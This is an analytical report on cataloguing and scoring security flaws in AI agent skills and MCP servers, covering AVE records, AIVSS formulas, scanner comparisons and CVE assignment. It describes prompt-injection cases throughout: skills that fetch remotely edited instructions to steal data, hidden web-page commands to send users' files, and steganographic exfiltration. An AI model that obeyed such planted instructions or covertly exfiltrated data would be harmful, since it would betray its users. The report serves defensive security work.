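At least four records concern exfiltration, meaning the theft of data from a system:

- **AVE-2026-00003:** data exfiltration via credential theft.
- **AVE-2026-00013:** exfiltration of personal information.
- **AVE-2026-00026:** exfiltration through encoded tool output.
- **AVE-2026-00039:** covert exfiltration through a steganographic channel, which hides the data inside something that looks harmless.

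The first two titles describe what data the attacker steals, and the other two describe how the attacker sends it out. Hiding a stolen password in encoded tool output would fit both 00003 and 00026. Bawbel's scanner treats these two as steps in a single attack and raises the severity to 9.8 if it finds both. That makes sense if 00003 covers only reading the credential, but its title also includes sending the data out.

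A contributor has to show that no existing record covers a proposed attack class, but Bawbel provides no test for deciding this. CVE's test, which is whether flaws can be fixed independently, would not help much because an attack class has no single fix. Bawbel could define classes by how the attacker reaches the agent, and use separate fields for what they steal and how they get it out. Until it adopts such a rule, the number of records is a poor measure of how many distinct attacks exist.

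AVE also overlaps with CWE. AVE-2026-00033, unsafe deserialization in a skill, describes the same mistake as CWE-502, a type that appeared often in GitHub's advisories. AVE-2026-00047 covers hard-coded credentials, which CWE lists as CWE-798, and AVE-2026-00040, on insecure output handling, resembles CWE-1426. Bawbel tells contributors not to submit generic web or API problems, but unsafe deserialization is a generic programming problem that is mostly the same in a skill as elsewhere. An AVE entry can still help by explaining what the bug looks like in a skill. A link to the CWE type would make the entry more useful, but the AVE schema has no field for one.

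Bawbel's totals also contain small errors. The May summary lists three high-severity records and two low-severity ones, but its table shows four and one. The later list of 48 has the correct high-severity total but still reports two low-severity records, while the table shows only AVE-2026-00014. The errors are probably there because contributors update the totals by hand. The errors don't affect any record's content, but a database that other people's tools rely on should generate its totals automatically.

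### Control and adoption

Bawbel owns the numbering system and the schema, and makes the final decision on every record. It says it will transfer AVE to a neutral body once enough people use it, but gives no threshold. It also promises not to exploit its control for commercial advantage. Its licence lets anyone copy and adapt the specification, so users would still have that if Bawbel closed or changed its mind.

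The catalogue also depends on Bawbel's scanner, because each new record needs at least one pattern rule there, so contributors have to submit changes to both projects. The requirement discourages vague entries, but it also favours attacks that contain recognisable phrases. A false expenses policy in a company's knowledge base may look exactly like a real one, and a backdoor in a model's weights contains no phrase to search for. Although the specification covers fine-tuned models, none of the 48 titles mentions a backdoored model.

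Bawbel's policy allows 14 days to publish an AVE submission, and the notice period for component publishers can add much more. That doesn't support Bawbel's claim that AVE processing is "near real-time". Bawbel lists CVE processing as taking days to months. GitHub published the CVE record for the MCP Inspector a week after reserving the ID, though a fair comparison would measure both systems from the first report.

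There is little sign that anyone outside Bawbel uses AVE. Socket, a company that monitors open-source packages, recorded 45 downloads a week for Bawbel's MCP server, which lets agents look up AVE records. Claude Code Marketplaces, a directory of add-ons, showed seven GitHub stars for the scanner. These counts exclude people who copy the records without installing anything. Still, no other vendor appears to use AVE numbers in its advisories.

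Published criticism of AVE is also scarce, probably because so few people have tried it. The most substantial outside response is a comment that Truong Bui, who makes a competing scanner, MCPSafe, left on one of Chak's posts. Bui agreed that remotely changed instructions are dangerous and praised Bawbel's requirement that users justify each suppressed finding. Bui also mentioned that MCPSafe uses AIVSS scores, but didn't say whether it would adopt AVE numbers.

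AVE's stated purpose is more modest than some of its proponents' titles suggest. Chak says that AVE isn't meant to replace CVE and that both are necessary. Under Bawbel's scheme, a code bug in a skill's script gets a CVE ID, and an instruction that hijacks the agent gets an AVE number. This doesn't match current practice, because CNAs already assign CVE IDs to products that let injected instructions take control. An AVE number could be useful alongside those IDs as a label for the attack.

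### Rival schemes

The closest rival for skills is OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10*. OWASP credits founding members from Microsoft, NIST, CISA and elsewhere, so the project has a much wider circle of contributors than AVE, though their involvement is not formal backing from those organisations. The list's fifth entry, AST05, is "Untrusted External Instructions". In Adversa AI's example, an author writes a clean skill that refers to an outside document, then edits that document after the skill passes review, adding an instruction to steal data. AVE-2026-00001 covers the same attack, so the class now has at least two identifiers. OWASP's list is more likely to become widely known, but AVE has room for narrower classes than a top ten does.

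Promptfoo's database of research on language-model security is also meant for people who test and defend agents. One entry, Promptfoo's *Dynamic security testing for third party agent skills*, recommends running an agent with and without a skill in otherwise identical conditions, using fake credentials. If the agent leaks a fake credential only when the skill is present, that is good evidence that the skill caused the leak. This test could catch harmful behaviour that a search for suspicious phrases would miss, as long as the test triggers it. However, the entry describes a defense, so its identifier could not be used to name a flaw.

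The CSAI Foundation may influence which lists stay in use, though it has not proposed one itself. It recently gained a formal role in vulnerability disclosure, according to SecurityBrief, and is working with existing numbering authorities on agent-specific flaws and on gaps in CVE and the NVD. If those authorities agree on how to handle agents, a separate numbering system could become less necessary.

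None of these efforts gives math-calculator its own number, but GCVE could. Besides publishing copies of CVE records, GCVE runs a numbering system in which independent authorities assign identifiers and decide what their own records mean. Its guidance explicitly allows records that don't fit the traditional idea of a vulnerability. A GCVE authority could therefore number a malicious skill, state where it came from and attach AVE-2026-00004 as the attack class. This flexibility makes it harder to combine records from several authorities, because one authority might assign an identifier to a single malicious skill while another assigns one to a whole campaign.

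## Scoring the severity of agent flaws

AVE gives every record a severity score and labels it AIVSS v0.8, but its formula isn't the one in OWASP's version 0.8 specification. The difference can turn a medium score into a critical one. Both formulas start from a CVSS base score and adjust it for the agent, because their designers think CVSS alone misses the severity an agent adds to a flaw.

### What CVSS can express

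To produce a CVSS 4.0 base score, an assessor answers questions about how an attack works, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how difficult the attack is. The assessor also rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the vulnerable system and in other systems the attack reaches. A calculator matches the answers to one of 270 groups that experts have already scored. It then subtracts a little if the flaw is milder than the worst case in its group.

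Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. A chatbot with no tools can at worst repeat the instruction or give a misleading answer. An agent that can read files and send email can carry it out, and an agent with memory might save it and follow it again in a later session.

CVSS can express much of this difference, because the assessor rates the damage. OWASP's specification scores two examples of prompt injection. In the first, an attacker gradually steers an online assistant into giving inaccurate answers, which scores 2.1. In the second, an attacker gets an agent with code-generation tools to infect a company's internal systems, which scores 9.4. Some of the gap is there because OWASP rated the first attack as harder to carry out. Both scores are probably too low, since OWASP counted the attacker's own typing as user interaction, a metric meant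 for the involvement of people other than the attacker.

CVSS works less well for a component that people install in many different agents, because a single base score can reflect only one level of damage. The score also barely reflects how often an attack works, since CVSS rates attack complexity only as low or high. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, agents obeyed the same hidden command 2 percent or 70 percent of the time, depending on the wording around it.

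*SkillVetBench* (2026) reports mean CVSS scores of only 1.84 for agent skills that expose data and 2.30 for those with supply chain problems, although a language model judge flagged both kinds as suspicious. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) argues that CVSS misses how easily someone can hijack a skill's instructions and how much more dangerous a skill becomes alongside others. But this study derived its CVSS scores from the skill files alone. An assessor who knew that the agent could read customer records could rate the damage higher under CVSS as it stands.

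Severity also depends on which factors a scheme includes. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) scored the same threats with CVSS 3.1 and with OWASP's older, general-purpose risk rating, which includes the attacker's motive as a factor. Six threats were critical on OWASP's scale and none were on CVSS's.

### Two formulas with one version number

*Agentic Vulnerability Enumeration (AVE) Records* gives this formula:

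AIVSS = ((CVSS base + AARS) / 2) × threat multiplier × mitigation factor

AARS, the agentic risk score, is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is lower if nobody has yet exploited the flaw, and the mitigation factor is lower if good defenses are in place.

The announcement by Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, is dated 19 March, and version 0.8 still appears to be the latest. Its formula is different:

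AIVSS = (*B* + (10 − *B*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

Here *B* is the CVSS base, *F* the sum of the ten factors, *T* the threat multiplier and *M* the mitigation factor.

The average comes from an earlier specification, in which OWASP wanted the flaw and the agent to count equally. That specification had no mitigation factor, so AVE is combining the old average with a newer multiplier and labeling the result with the new version number.

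The factors also differ slightly. This table summarises OWASP's current criteria and gives AVE's values for its first record, the skill that fetches its instructions from the internet.

| Factor | Scores 0 if | Scores 1 if | AVE-2026-00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | The agent acts alone in critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | It has none, or can only read | Its tools are broad and powerful | 1 |
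| Natural language | Only structured inputs control it | Prompts directly drive its plans and tools | 1 |
| Context | It ignores its surroundings | Broad signals from its surroundings drive decisions | Not used |
| Non-determinism | The same input gives the same result | Results vary widely, with weak safeguards | 1 |
| Opacity | Logs explain every decision | Nobody can trace why it acted | Not used |
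| Persistence | It has no memory | It remembers across sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | It uses one fixed account | It can switch roles or reach other customers' data | 0 |
| Multi-agent | It works alone | It coordinates with many agents | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | Its configuration never changes | It can alter its tools or run code it generates | 1 |

AVE replaces context and opacity with access to sensitive data (0.5) and external dependencies (1), which brings the sum to 7.5. The CVSS base is 8.5 and both multipliers are 1, so AVE's score is (8.5 + 7.5) / 2 = 8.0, or high. OWASP's formula gives 8.5 + 1.5 × 0.75 = 9.6, or critical. The OWASP rating would still be critical with any values of context and opacity in place of AVE's two factors, because the sum would be between 6 and 8 and the score between 9.4 and 9.7.

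### How averaging lowers serious flaws

With both multipliers at 1, a single factor can change AVE's score by at most 0.5, and all ten together by at most 5. A critical score of 9.0 requires the base and the factors to sum to 18 before rounding, so even a flaw with a base of 10 isn't critical unless the factors add up to at least 8.

The average also lowers the score of any flaw whose base score is higher than its factor sum. A flaw with a base score of 9.8 falls to 5.9 in an agent whose factors sum to 2. Such a flaw might let anyone on the internet take over the machine, and the agent's lack of memory wouldn't make that less harmful. In AVE's list from May, 40 of the 45 records were rated medium and none were rated critical.

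The next table applies both formulas to the same inputs, with all multipliers at 1. The second and fourth rows are hypothetical.

| Example | CVSS base | Factor sum | AVE's formula | OWASP's v0.8 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVE-2026-00001 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 (high) | 9.6 (critical) |
| A serious bug in a simple agent | 9.8 | 2.0 | 5.9 (medium) | 9.8 (critical) |
| OWASP's gradually steered assistant | 2.1 | 6.5 | 4.3 (medium) | 7.2 (high) |
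| A harmless bug in the same assistant | 0.0 | 6.5 | 3.3 (low) | 6.5 (medium) |

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a study of a protocol that lets agents make payments, uses the average, as Bawbel does. It came out five months after version 0.8 but explicitly uses version 0.5. One attack it considers, which reuses a customer's payment authorisation, has a CVSS base score of 8.9. The attack scores 6.3 against a single agent and 6.7 if several agents can reuse the authorisation at once. With the same inputs, OWASP's current formula gives 9.3 and 9.4. An AIVSS score is therefore hard to interpret unless its publisher also gives the formula.

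### Problems with OWASP's current formula

OWASP's new formula adds part of the gap between the CVSS base score and 10, so accounting for the agent can no longer lower a flaw's score. But it pushes most scores towards the top of the scale. Under CVSS, three of OWASP's ten worked examples are critical, three are high, three are medium and one is low. Under AIVSS, seven are critical and three are high. The two prompt injections are 7.3 points apart in CVSS but only 2.8 apart in AIVSS, at 7.1 and 9.9, even though AIVSS is meant to show how much agents differ.

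A flaw that does no damage, like the bug in the last row of the table, should score zero in any agent. But OWASP's formula has no exception for a base score of zero, and it largely measures how powerful the agent is.

OWASP's advice on fixing flaws reflects this. When the agent adds much more to the score than the flaw does, OWASP recommends restricting the agent and warns that patching alone "will not materially reduce AIVSS risk". Restricting the agent is sensible if the patch is only partial, as with most defenses against prompt injection. But the warning doesn't apply to a patch that removes the flaw completely, because no flaw remains to be scored.

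The mitigation factor can bring a flaw's final score below its CVSS score, which OWASP calls a "risk floor". Strong mitigation multiplies the whole result by 0.67, so no flaw with strong mitigation can score above 6.7. OWASP describes 0.67 as provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report results.

Assessors can also disagree about the factors. OWASP gives the gradually steered assistant a full point for self-modification because the assistant "updates its own goal state". But OWASP's criteria reserve a full point for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or generate or run code. An agent that can change only its own prompts or configuration gets half a point. With half a point, this example would fall from 7.1 to 6.7, and from high to medium severity. OWASP tells readers to rely on severity bands instead of decimals, but that doesn't help when one doubtful judgment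 changes the band.

Some capabilities count twice. In OWASP's example of the infected company, the agent's coding tools raise the CVSS rating for damage and then add another full point under "tools". The treatment of non-determinism is also questionable, because it always raises the score even though unpredictable behaviour may mean that an attack usually fails.

Another objection is that both AIVSS formulas do arithmetic on CVSS scores, which are ordinal according to the tool *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*. Ordinal scores put flaws in order, but the step from 5 to 6 needn't equal the step from 9 to 10. The tool therefore sorts and groups CVSS scores instead of doing arithmetic on them. OWASP tells users not to average AIVSS scores because they are ordinal too.

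### Chak's chatbot and agent

As an example of what CVSS can't express, Chak gave a prompt injection that scores 4.0 in a chatbot and 8.5 in a more powerful agent. AVE's formula can't produce that difference either, because its base and multipliers are fixed.

A gap of 4.5 points requires the two factor sums to differ by 9. The chatbot already takes instructions in natural language and behaves unpredictably. If it scores 1 on each of those factors, the agent's sum can exceed the chatbot's by at most 8, so the gap can't be more than 4.0. Chak's agent also differs from the chatbot in only three named respects: memory, tools and the ability to start other agents. If the other seven factors stay the same, the gap is at most 1.5, and the agent scores at most 5.5.

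Chak could reach 8.5 by giving the agent a higher CVSS base score, since the injection does more damage in the agent. That would be reasonable, but CVSS would then capture part of the difference.

OWASP's actual version 0.8 formula can produce both of Chak's numbers. With a base of 2.5, a factor sum of 2 gives the chatbot's 4.0 and a sum of 8 gives the agent's 8.5. But the agent would then need six more factor points than the chatbot, still twice as many as Chak's three differences could add.

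### Can a catalogue score an attack class?

Most of the factors describe a particular agent. A skill that fetches outside instructions might run in an agent that deploys code unsupervised or in one that asks before every action, and AVE can't determine which. The CVSS base score has the same problem because it depends on what the agent can reach.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) scored prompt injection against a medical assistant by borrowing representative CVE records, one for direct injection and another for indirect injection. This gives this class of flaw a score based on real cases, but the damage done in other products may be a poor guide to what a hospital should expect.

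The best argument for a default score is that a scanner may produce hundreds of findings before anyone has examined the agents involved, and its users need somewhere to start. AVE's record format also includes the factor values, so a company can replace the ones that don't apply. If the company's agent asks before every action, has no memory and can't modify itself, the factor sum for AVE-2026-00001 drops from 7.5 to 5, and AVE's formula gives 6.8 instead of 8.0.

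A range would be more informative than a default. If AVE fixed only the factors that this attack clearly needs (natural language and external dependencies), its formula would give scores from 5.3 to 9.3, and readers would see that they had to look at their own agent.

Westcott (2026), in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*, argues that only the developers of AI products are likely to have the expertise for AIVSS, although the organisations that deploy agents have to supply the factors. These organisations may also lack the time, because OWASP wants a new assessment whenever an agent's risk profile changes. Westcott counted 555 releases of OpenAI's coding agent Codex between January and mid-July 2026. If 3 percent of them changed its risk profile, a company using Codex would have had to rescore each flaw at least 15 times.

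The 3 percent is an assumption, and Westcott's employer sells a competing way to assess software risk, but the burden is real. Westcott is wrong that AIVSS needs a published CVE record. It needs a CVSS score, which anyone can work out, and OWASP's ten examples are scenarios without CVE IDs.

### Scoring the agent in front of you

A company could instead use CVSS's environmental metrics, which let it adjust a published score for its own systems. For example, it can lower the rating for stolen data if its agent can't send anything outside the company, or give confidentiality more weight if the agent handles medical files. OWASP's earlier specification recommended using the adjusted score in place of the base score in the AIVSS formula.

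For many flaws, the adjusted CVSS score would be enough. It reflects what the agent's tools can do without counting it twice, and it keeps the flaw on the same scale as the company's other software bugs. Like AIVSS, it takes work for each agent, and it doesn't directly account for poor logging or unpredictable behaviour. CVSS's supplemental metrics can record whether attackers could automate an exploit and how hard it would be to recover from an attack such as memory poisoning, but they don't change the score.

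Another option is to test the agent and grade what it does. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) assigns each test run a level from 0 to 6 according to the worst action the agent took. At level 0, the agent does only what the user asked or refuses the injected instruction. At level 6, its actions escalate, for instance when it sends private content to an outsider and then deletes the record of sending it. Grading runs this way showed that a defense with a reported attack success rate of zero still let the agent leak information beyond its permitted scope. Such a grade describes one agent under the attacks the testers tried, so a catalogue could publish it as evidence about that agent but not as the severity of a whole class of flaws.

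## Matching catalogue entries to real components

A severity score is useful to an administrator only if they can tell whether the flawed component is installed. This was easy for the MCP Inspector, because a scanner could compare a package name and version number with the published record. Skills are harder to match. An administrator can look for a skill's name and version, a hash of its files, or its behaviour, but each method fails in different circumstances.

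### Names and versions

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only a name and a description at the top of a SKILL.md file. It has no version field, though authors can add a version number under optional metadata. Two authors can also choose the same name. *Agent Skills: A Data-Driven Analysis of Claude Skills* (2026) found that 46.3 percent of marketplace listings shared a name with at least one other, ignoring capitals and special characters. An alert that identifies skills by a shared name would therefore reach many people who have nothing to fix, and would miss a harmful copy with a new name.

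Attackers publish malicious skills in bulk. VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines, analysed 314 skills from a single ClawHub user who consistently used them to deliver malware. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a technical report by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), confirmed 76 malicious skills, a count that includes copies republished under a new ID or author. A catalogue that identifies skills by name needs an entry for each of these skills, so its size is a poor guide to how many different attacks exist.

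The defender also needs an inventory to compare with the catalogue. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes one that records each skill's name, version, format and hash in CycloneDX, which existing security tools can read. For MCP servers, *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) argues that an inventory should cover the tool names, descriptions and parameters that the server presents to the agent, as well as the package name and version, because they influence what the agent does.

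### File hashes

A hash is a fingerprint computed from a file's contents. OpenClaw packs each skill on ClawHub into a ZIP file in a fixed way, computes the ZIP file's hash and looks that hash up in VirusTotal's database. If the hash matches one in the database, the two files are almost certainly identical, so matching them requires no interpretation.

Matching by hash has a weakness, because any change to the files produces a different hash. OpenClaw's bundle includes a file with the publisher's details, so the same instructions from another account should have a different hash. Outside ClawHub, *SkillCenter* (2026) found 41 copies of a popular skill in 35 repositories, with identical instructions but different headers, and no two files had the same hash. Hashing the instructions separately would have matched all 41. But a catalogue can't ignore the headers, because they contain the skill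 descriptions that an agent reads at startup, and an attacker could put harmful text there.

Hashes can't match a reworded skill to the original, so the alternative is to measure similarity. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that compares the headers, prose and code of two skills separately and combines the results. In a test on 150 related and 150 unrelated pairs of skills, it found 139 of the related pairs and wrongly flagged seven unrelated ones. Both the prose and the code differed substantially in all 11 pairs it missed. Among 137,470 real skills, 14.6 percent were exact duplicates, but 66.8 percent closely resembled at least one other.

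Similar text is poor evidence that two skills are both malicious, though. Zhu and colleagues identified 22 skills that installed a known data-stealing program. The skills most similar to them had similarity scores of 0.94 to 0.96 out of 1, but only three of these pairs shared the malware. The others shared only the legitimate part of the skill. A catalogue that treated a high score as a match would mostly have flagged harmless skills.

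Linking similar skills can also group skills that have little in common, because A can resemble B and B can resemble C without A resembling C. When Zhu and colleagues grouped skills this way, the largest group contained 61,651 skills, or 45 percent of the total. An entry for one malicious skill in that group can't sensibly apply to all the others.

### Instructions from elsewhere

A skill's version number and hash don't reveal changes to instructions that the skill fetches from the internet, as in AVE-2026-00001. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes researchers who got such a skill past review, waited for it to gain users and then put an attack on the page it fetched. The same researchers scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822 (12.5 percent) referred to at least one outside source of instructions that could change, though most of the people who wrote those skills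 are presumably honest.

A catalogue entry can list the external address that a skill contacts. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) proposes an inventory called SkillBOM that records the external services each skill uses, so a defender could find every installed skill that depends on a bad service. This would work well against a campaign like ClawSwarm, in which many skills contact the same network, until the attacker moved to a new address.

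| Method | The skill is copied under a new name | The skill is reworded | The skill loads outside instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Misses the copy | Still matches if the name and version stay the same, even if the author has removed the harm | Matches, but can't show what the instructions now contain |
| File hash | Matches only if every file is identical | Misses it | Same problem as name and version |
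| Behaviour | Should match | Should match, if the assessor recognises the behaviour | Finds the order to fetch instructions, but sees their contents only if it fetches them too |

### Identifying the behaviour

A May 2026 CSO Online article proposes identifying skills by their behaviour, so that copies can be recognised when they return under new names. The fingerprint would cover where data goes, which outside services an agent joins and which tools it calls on the user's behalf. The article also recommends that registries publish their takedowns and that suppliers disclose the flaws they fix silently.

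Running a skill and recording the agent's actions would solve part of the wording problem, because two differently worded skills could leave the same trace. But the trace also depends on the model, the task and what a remote address returns at the time. The method suits ClawSwarm, one of the article's two examples, because its regular check-ins with an outside server are distinctive. It is a poor fit for the other example, Derp, which makes no network calls. An agent using Derp would read and write files much as it does for any coding job. The harm is in the quality of the code, which the proposed fingerprint doesn't measure.

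The harder problem is how precisely to describe a behaviour. An entry described as "send a secret over the network" would match a skill that sends a user's API key to a stranger, but also the many legitimate skills that send a key to the service that issued it. A narrower entry could specify a recipient with no right to the key, but somebody would then have to establish who owns the address and what the user agreed to. Readers of AVE's one-sentence fingerprints have to make the same judgement.

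### How SkillSpector works

Scanners already try to recognise behaviour from a skill's files. NVIDIA's open-source *SkillSpector*, for example, combines three methods. NVIDIA advertises 64 patterns in 16 categories, and the tables in its May 2026 documentation match those totals, though later versions may differ.

1. **Fixed patterns.** The scanner searches for suspicious phrases, hidden characters, dangerous function calls and signatures of known malware. It also checks the skill's software dependencies for known vulnerabilities.
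2. **Data-flow analysis.** It traces whether data from a sensitive source, such as a stored password, reaches a risky destination, such as a network request. This can link two lines that look harmless separately.
3. **A model as judge.** An optional second stage has a language model consider the context and intent of each finding and remove false alarms.

The scanner then adds 50 points for a credential that flows to the network and 10 for an outside transmission, and multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill has executable scripts. A skill with scripts and both findings would score 78 out of 100 and get the advice "do not install". A skill that uses its own key to call its own service could trigger both findings, unless the model identified the connection as legitimate.

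NVIDIA says the model raises precision to about 87 percent. That figure probably comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues' test of SkillScan, since SkillSpector is based on their research and the documentation describes no separate test. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's scanner did worse with its language model switched on. It found about 68 of 80 malicious skills, down from 73, and wrongly flagged 40 of 60 benign ones, up from 33. The two modes used different rules for turning findings into a verdict, which may explain some of the change.

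Like other static scanners, SkillSpector doesn't run the skill, so it can't observe what an agent would do. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) reports that its scanner can't examine code fetched from the network. The scanner missed a vulnerability in which a skill manager downloaded content during installation and the agent loaded it as instructions in later sessions.

### Six scanners compared

*Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of what scanners report. One of its examples is voice-message, a skill that passes an access token to a script as part of a command. Snyk's scanner reported a serious credential risk and recommended blocking the skill. SkillSpector reported missing user warnings and let it pass. Socket and Agent Trust Hub also passed it and reported nothing about the token.

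Gao and colleagues examined whether such reports describe different risks or the same risk in different words. They reviewed 34 academic papers and 15 industry sources and built a common classification of threats by source, mechanism and intended harm. They then translated each scanner's categories into this classification.

They used two samples. For the first, they found 1,082 candidate skills that seemed to be on both ClawHub and skills.sh, and kept the 386 with public reports from all four scanners just mentioned. For the second, they ran three open-source scanners (SkillSpector, Cisco's scanner, and Caterpillar in a mode that relies only on fixed patterns) on 350 malicious skills from MalSkillBench. All three produced usable reports for 317 of these skills.

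For each skill, they compared the sets of mechanisms *A* and *B* that two scanners reported, using Jaccard similarity:

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The result is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing. The averages exclude skills where neither scanner reported a mechanism.

| Scanners | Sample | Skills included | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk and Agent Trust Hub | Marketplace | 274 | 0.169 |
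| SkillSpector and Snyk | Marketplace | 206 | 0.059 |
| SkillSpector and Agent Trust Hub | Marketplace | 271 | 0.052 |
| SkillSpector and Socket | Marketplace | 115 | 0.007 |
| Socket and Agent Trust Hub | Marketplace | 252 | 0.001 |
| Snyk and Socket | Marketplace | 152 | 0.000 |
| Cisco and Caterpillar | Malicious | 308 | 0.171 |
| SkillSpector and Caterpillar | Malicious | 237 | 0.056 |
| Cisco and SkillSpector | Malicious | 290 | 0.028 |

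Socket scored low mostly because it reported a mechanism for only three of the 386 skills. SkillSpector and Snyk disagreed more directly, with no mechanism in common for 37 of the 59 skills where both reported one.

Gao and colleagues also counted each mechanism once per skill. Only one scanner reported the mechanism in 79.9 percent of the 773 cases in the marketplace sample and 82.4 percent of the 828 cases in the malicious sample. Agent Trust Hub alone reported 72.3 percent of the marketplace cases, and adding SkillSpector raised the total to 91.5 percent. Socket reported nothing that the others had missed. These percentages are shares of what the scanners reported, and nobody checked how many reports were correct or how many threats all the scanners missed.

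Some of the disagreement between scanners is only about names. In a skill called metamask, Cisco and Caterpillar both flagged the same command, which downloads a script and runs it. Cisco called it a supply chain attack, while Caterpillar filed it under data exfiltration and described it as remote code execution. The study counted these as two different mechanisms, so its figures overstate how often scanners detect different things, though it doesn't estimate by how much.

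Of 168 threat categories from four scanners, a security standard and a rule catalogue, 58.9 percent didn't specify the attacker's intended harm. A single category can also cover several behaviours. Cisco classified three findings about a skill called botroast as data exfiltration, but they concerned a daily schedule for submitting data, access to the whole workspace and a command that sent personal files out.

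Single labels also describe malicious skills poorly. In the second sample, 85.5 percent of the 317 skills used at least two mechanisms, and the skills had 158 different combinations of source, mechanism and harm. These figures are less certain than the comparison of scanners, because a language model helped fill in missing details and nobody had finished reviewing its additions.

### Who settles a disputed match

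CSO Online doesn't say who would decide whether two skills behave the same way. One option is the method Gao and colleagues used to compare 90 pairs of risk categories. Two of them judged each pair independently, and a third person settled disagreements. They found one pair equivalent, 26 that overlapped, nine in which one category contained the other, and 54 with nothing in common. If categories with written definitions so rarely match, a catalogue can't merge entries from different scanners by comparing their labels. People would have to examine the skills themselves, which is slow work for a registry with tens of thousands of them.

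Appeals are currently informal. A publisher who thinks ClawHub has wrongly flagged a skill can email OpenClaw. The maintainers of *Scientific Agent Skills* publish a document that explains recurring false alarms and offer a way to contest findings.

*ClawHub Security Signals* suggests that decisions would be better based on separate facts about each skill, such as its declared purpose, what it does, what access it needs and where it sends data. Reviewers would record these facts, and the results would show where they disagreed. This would help in cases like the Roku controller published by a known OpenClaw maintainer, which ClawHub marked suspicious because it included ways to send commands that its description didn't properly disclose. The disclosure can be corrected without determining the maintainer's motives.

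Other disputes are about policy. ClawHub judged a browser skill malicious because it promoted ways around CAPTCHAs and bot detection, although it did not necessarily harm the person installing it. Another registry might reasonably allow it.

A behavioural catalogue would need a written test for each entry, with examples of skills that match and legitimate ones that nearly do. A match should start a review. The decision should apply to the exact copy the reviewer examined, identified by its hash, so that a mistake affects only that copy. The company that makes the scanner shouldn't have the final say, since it would be judging its own product.

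### Prevalence figures and catalogues built from scans

*ClawHub Security Signals* compared VirusTotal, a static scanner and SkillSpector on 67,453 skills. The share of risky skills depends almost entirely on how one combines them:

| Rule for counting a skill | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| All three scanners flag it | 0.7% |
| The static scanner flags it | 6.6% |
| VirusTotal flags it | 7.7% |
| SkillSpector flags it | 48.7% |
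| At least one scanner flags it | 52.8% |

Of the flagged skills, 81.9 percent were flagged by only one scanner. Agreement between any two scanners was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of at most 0.082. The study, whose authors work for OpenClaw's foundation and NVIDIA, deliberately does not estimate how many skills are malicious.

Counting only unanimous findings wouldn't give the true figure either, because the scanners detect different things. ClawHub's automated review, which also considers a skill's origin, classified 206 skills as malicious. VirusTotal flagged 150 of them and SkillSpector only 14. SkillSpector reported data exfiltration in 2,192 skills, but ClawHub rated more than half of those clean.

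Holzbauer and colleagues found the same pattern on skills.sh. Of 27,111 skills that five scanners had all examined, at least one scanner flagged 31 percent, and all five flagged only 33 skills. The rate also depended on the unit of counting, rising from 19.3 percent of skills to 45.9 percent of repositories when they counted a repository as malicious if any scanner flagged any skill in it. A prevalence figure such as the often-quoted 26.1 percent therefore needs to come with the scanner's name and version and the rule for counting.

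A catalogue that turned every scanner alert into an entry would consist mostly of mistakes. If 100 of 10,000 skills were malicious, Cisco's scanner without its language model would flag about 91 of them and 5,445 harmless skills, based on the error rates from *The Devil Wears Markdown*. Its false alarm rate is probably lower in practice, since Holzbauer and colleagues found that it flagged only 14 percent of skills on skills.sh. Even a 14 percent false alarm rate would produce about 15 wrong entries for each correct one.

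Some alerts concern groups of skills rather than a particular one. A scan of the *Scientific Agent Skills* library produced 449 such findings, one of which treated nearly every skill that reads data as part of a possible relay for stealing it. The library's maintainers warn that their scan counts are "not a vulnerability census". Cataloguers could use such findings to decide what to examine first, but they should create an entry only after someone has confirmed the harmful behaviour in a specific copy.

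## Who assigns identifiers and completes the records

In the CVE system, the supplier of a flawed product usually gets the first chance to record a confirmed flaw, even though it may prefer to keep the flaw secret. The public record may still need added detail, known as enrichment. An agent flaw can therefore qualify for a CVE ID and never get one, or get one with a record too sparse for a scanner to use.

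### First refusal and the 72-hour rule

The CVE Program gives a "right of first refusal" to the CNA whose scope fits the product best, which is often the supplier. The supplier usually knows best which versions contain the flaw, and it can publish the record alongside the fix. But the supplier is then also the first to decide whether its own product has a vulnerability.

If the supplier doesn't assign an ID, the next step depends on whether the flaw is already public. It may involve a Root, which oversees a group of CNAs, or a CNA of last resort, such as MITRE, which can assign an ID when no other CNA will.

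| Is the flaw public? | What the supplier's CNA does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Announces in advance that it won't assign an ID, refuses within 72 hours, or doesn't answer within 72 hours | The Root decides whether a vulnerability exists. If so, it must have another CNA assign an ID within 72 hours of learning of the refusal |
| No | Denies that a vulnerability exists | The researcher has to use the program's dispute process |
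| No | Accepts that it exists but won't assign an ID | The researcher can ask a CNA of last resort, or assign the ID if they are a CNA with suitable scope |
| No | Doesn't answer | The first-refusal rule sets no deadline, although CNAs must respond "in a timely manner" |

A public flaw could thus get an ID about six days after the first request if the Root hears about the refusal promptly and agrees that the flaw is a vulnerability. A researcher who has promised to keep the flaw secret can't use this route.

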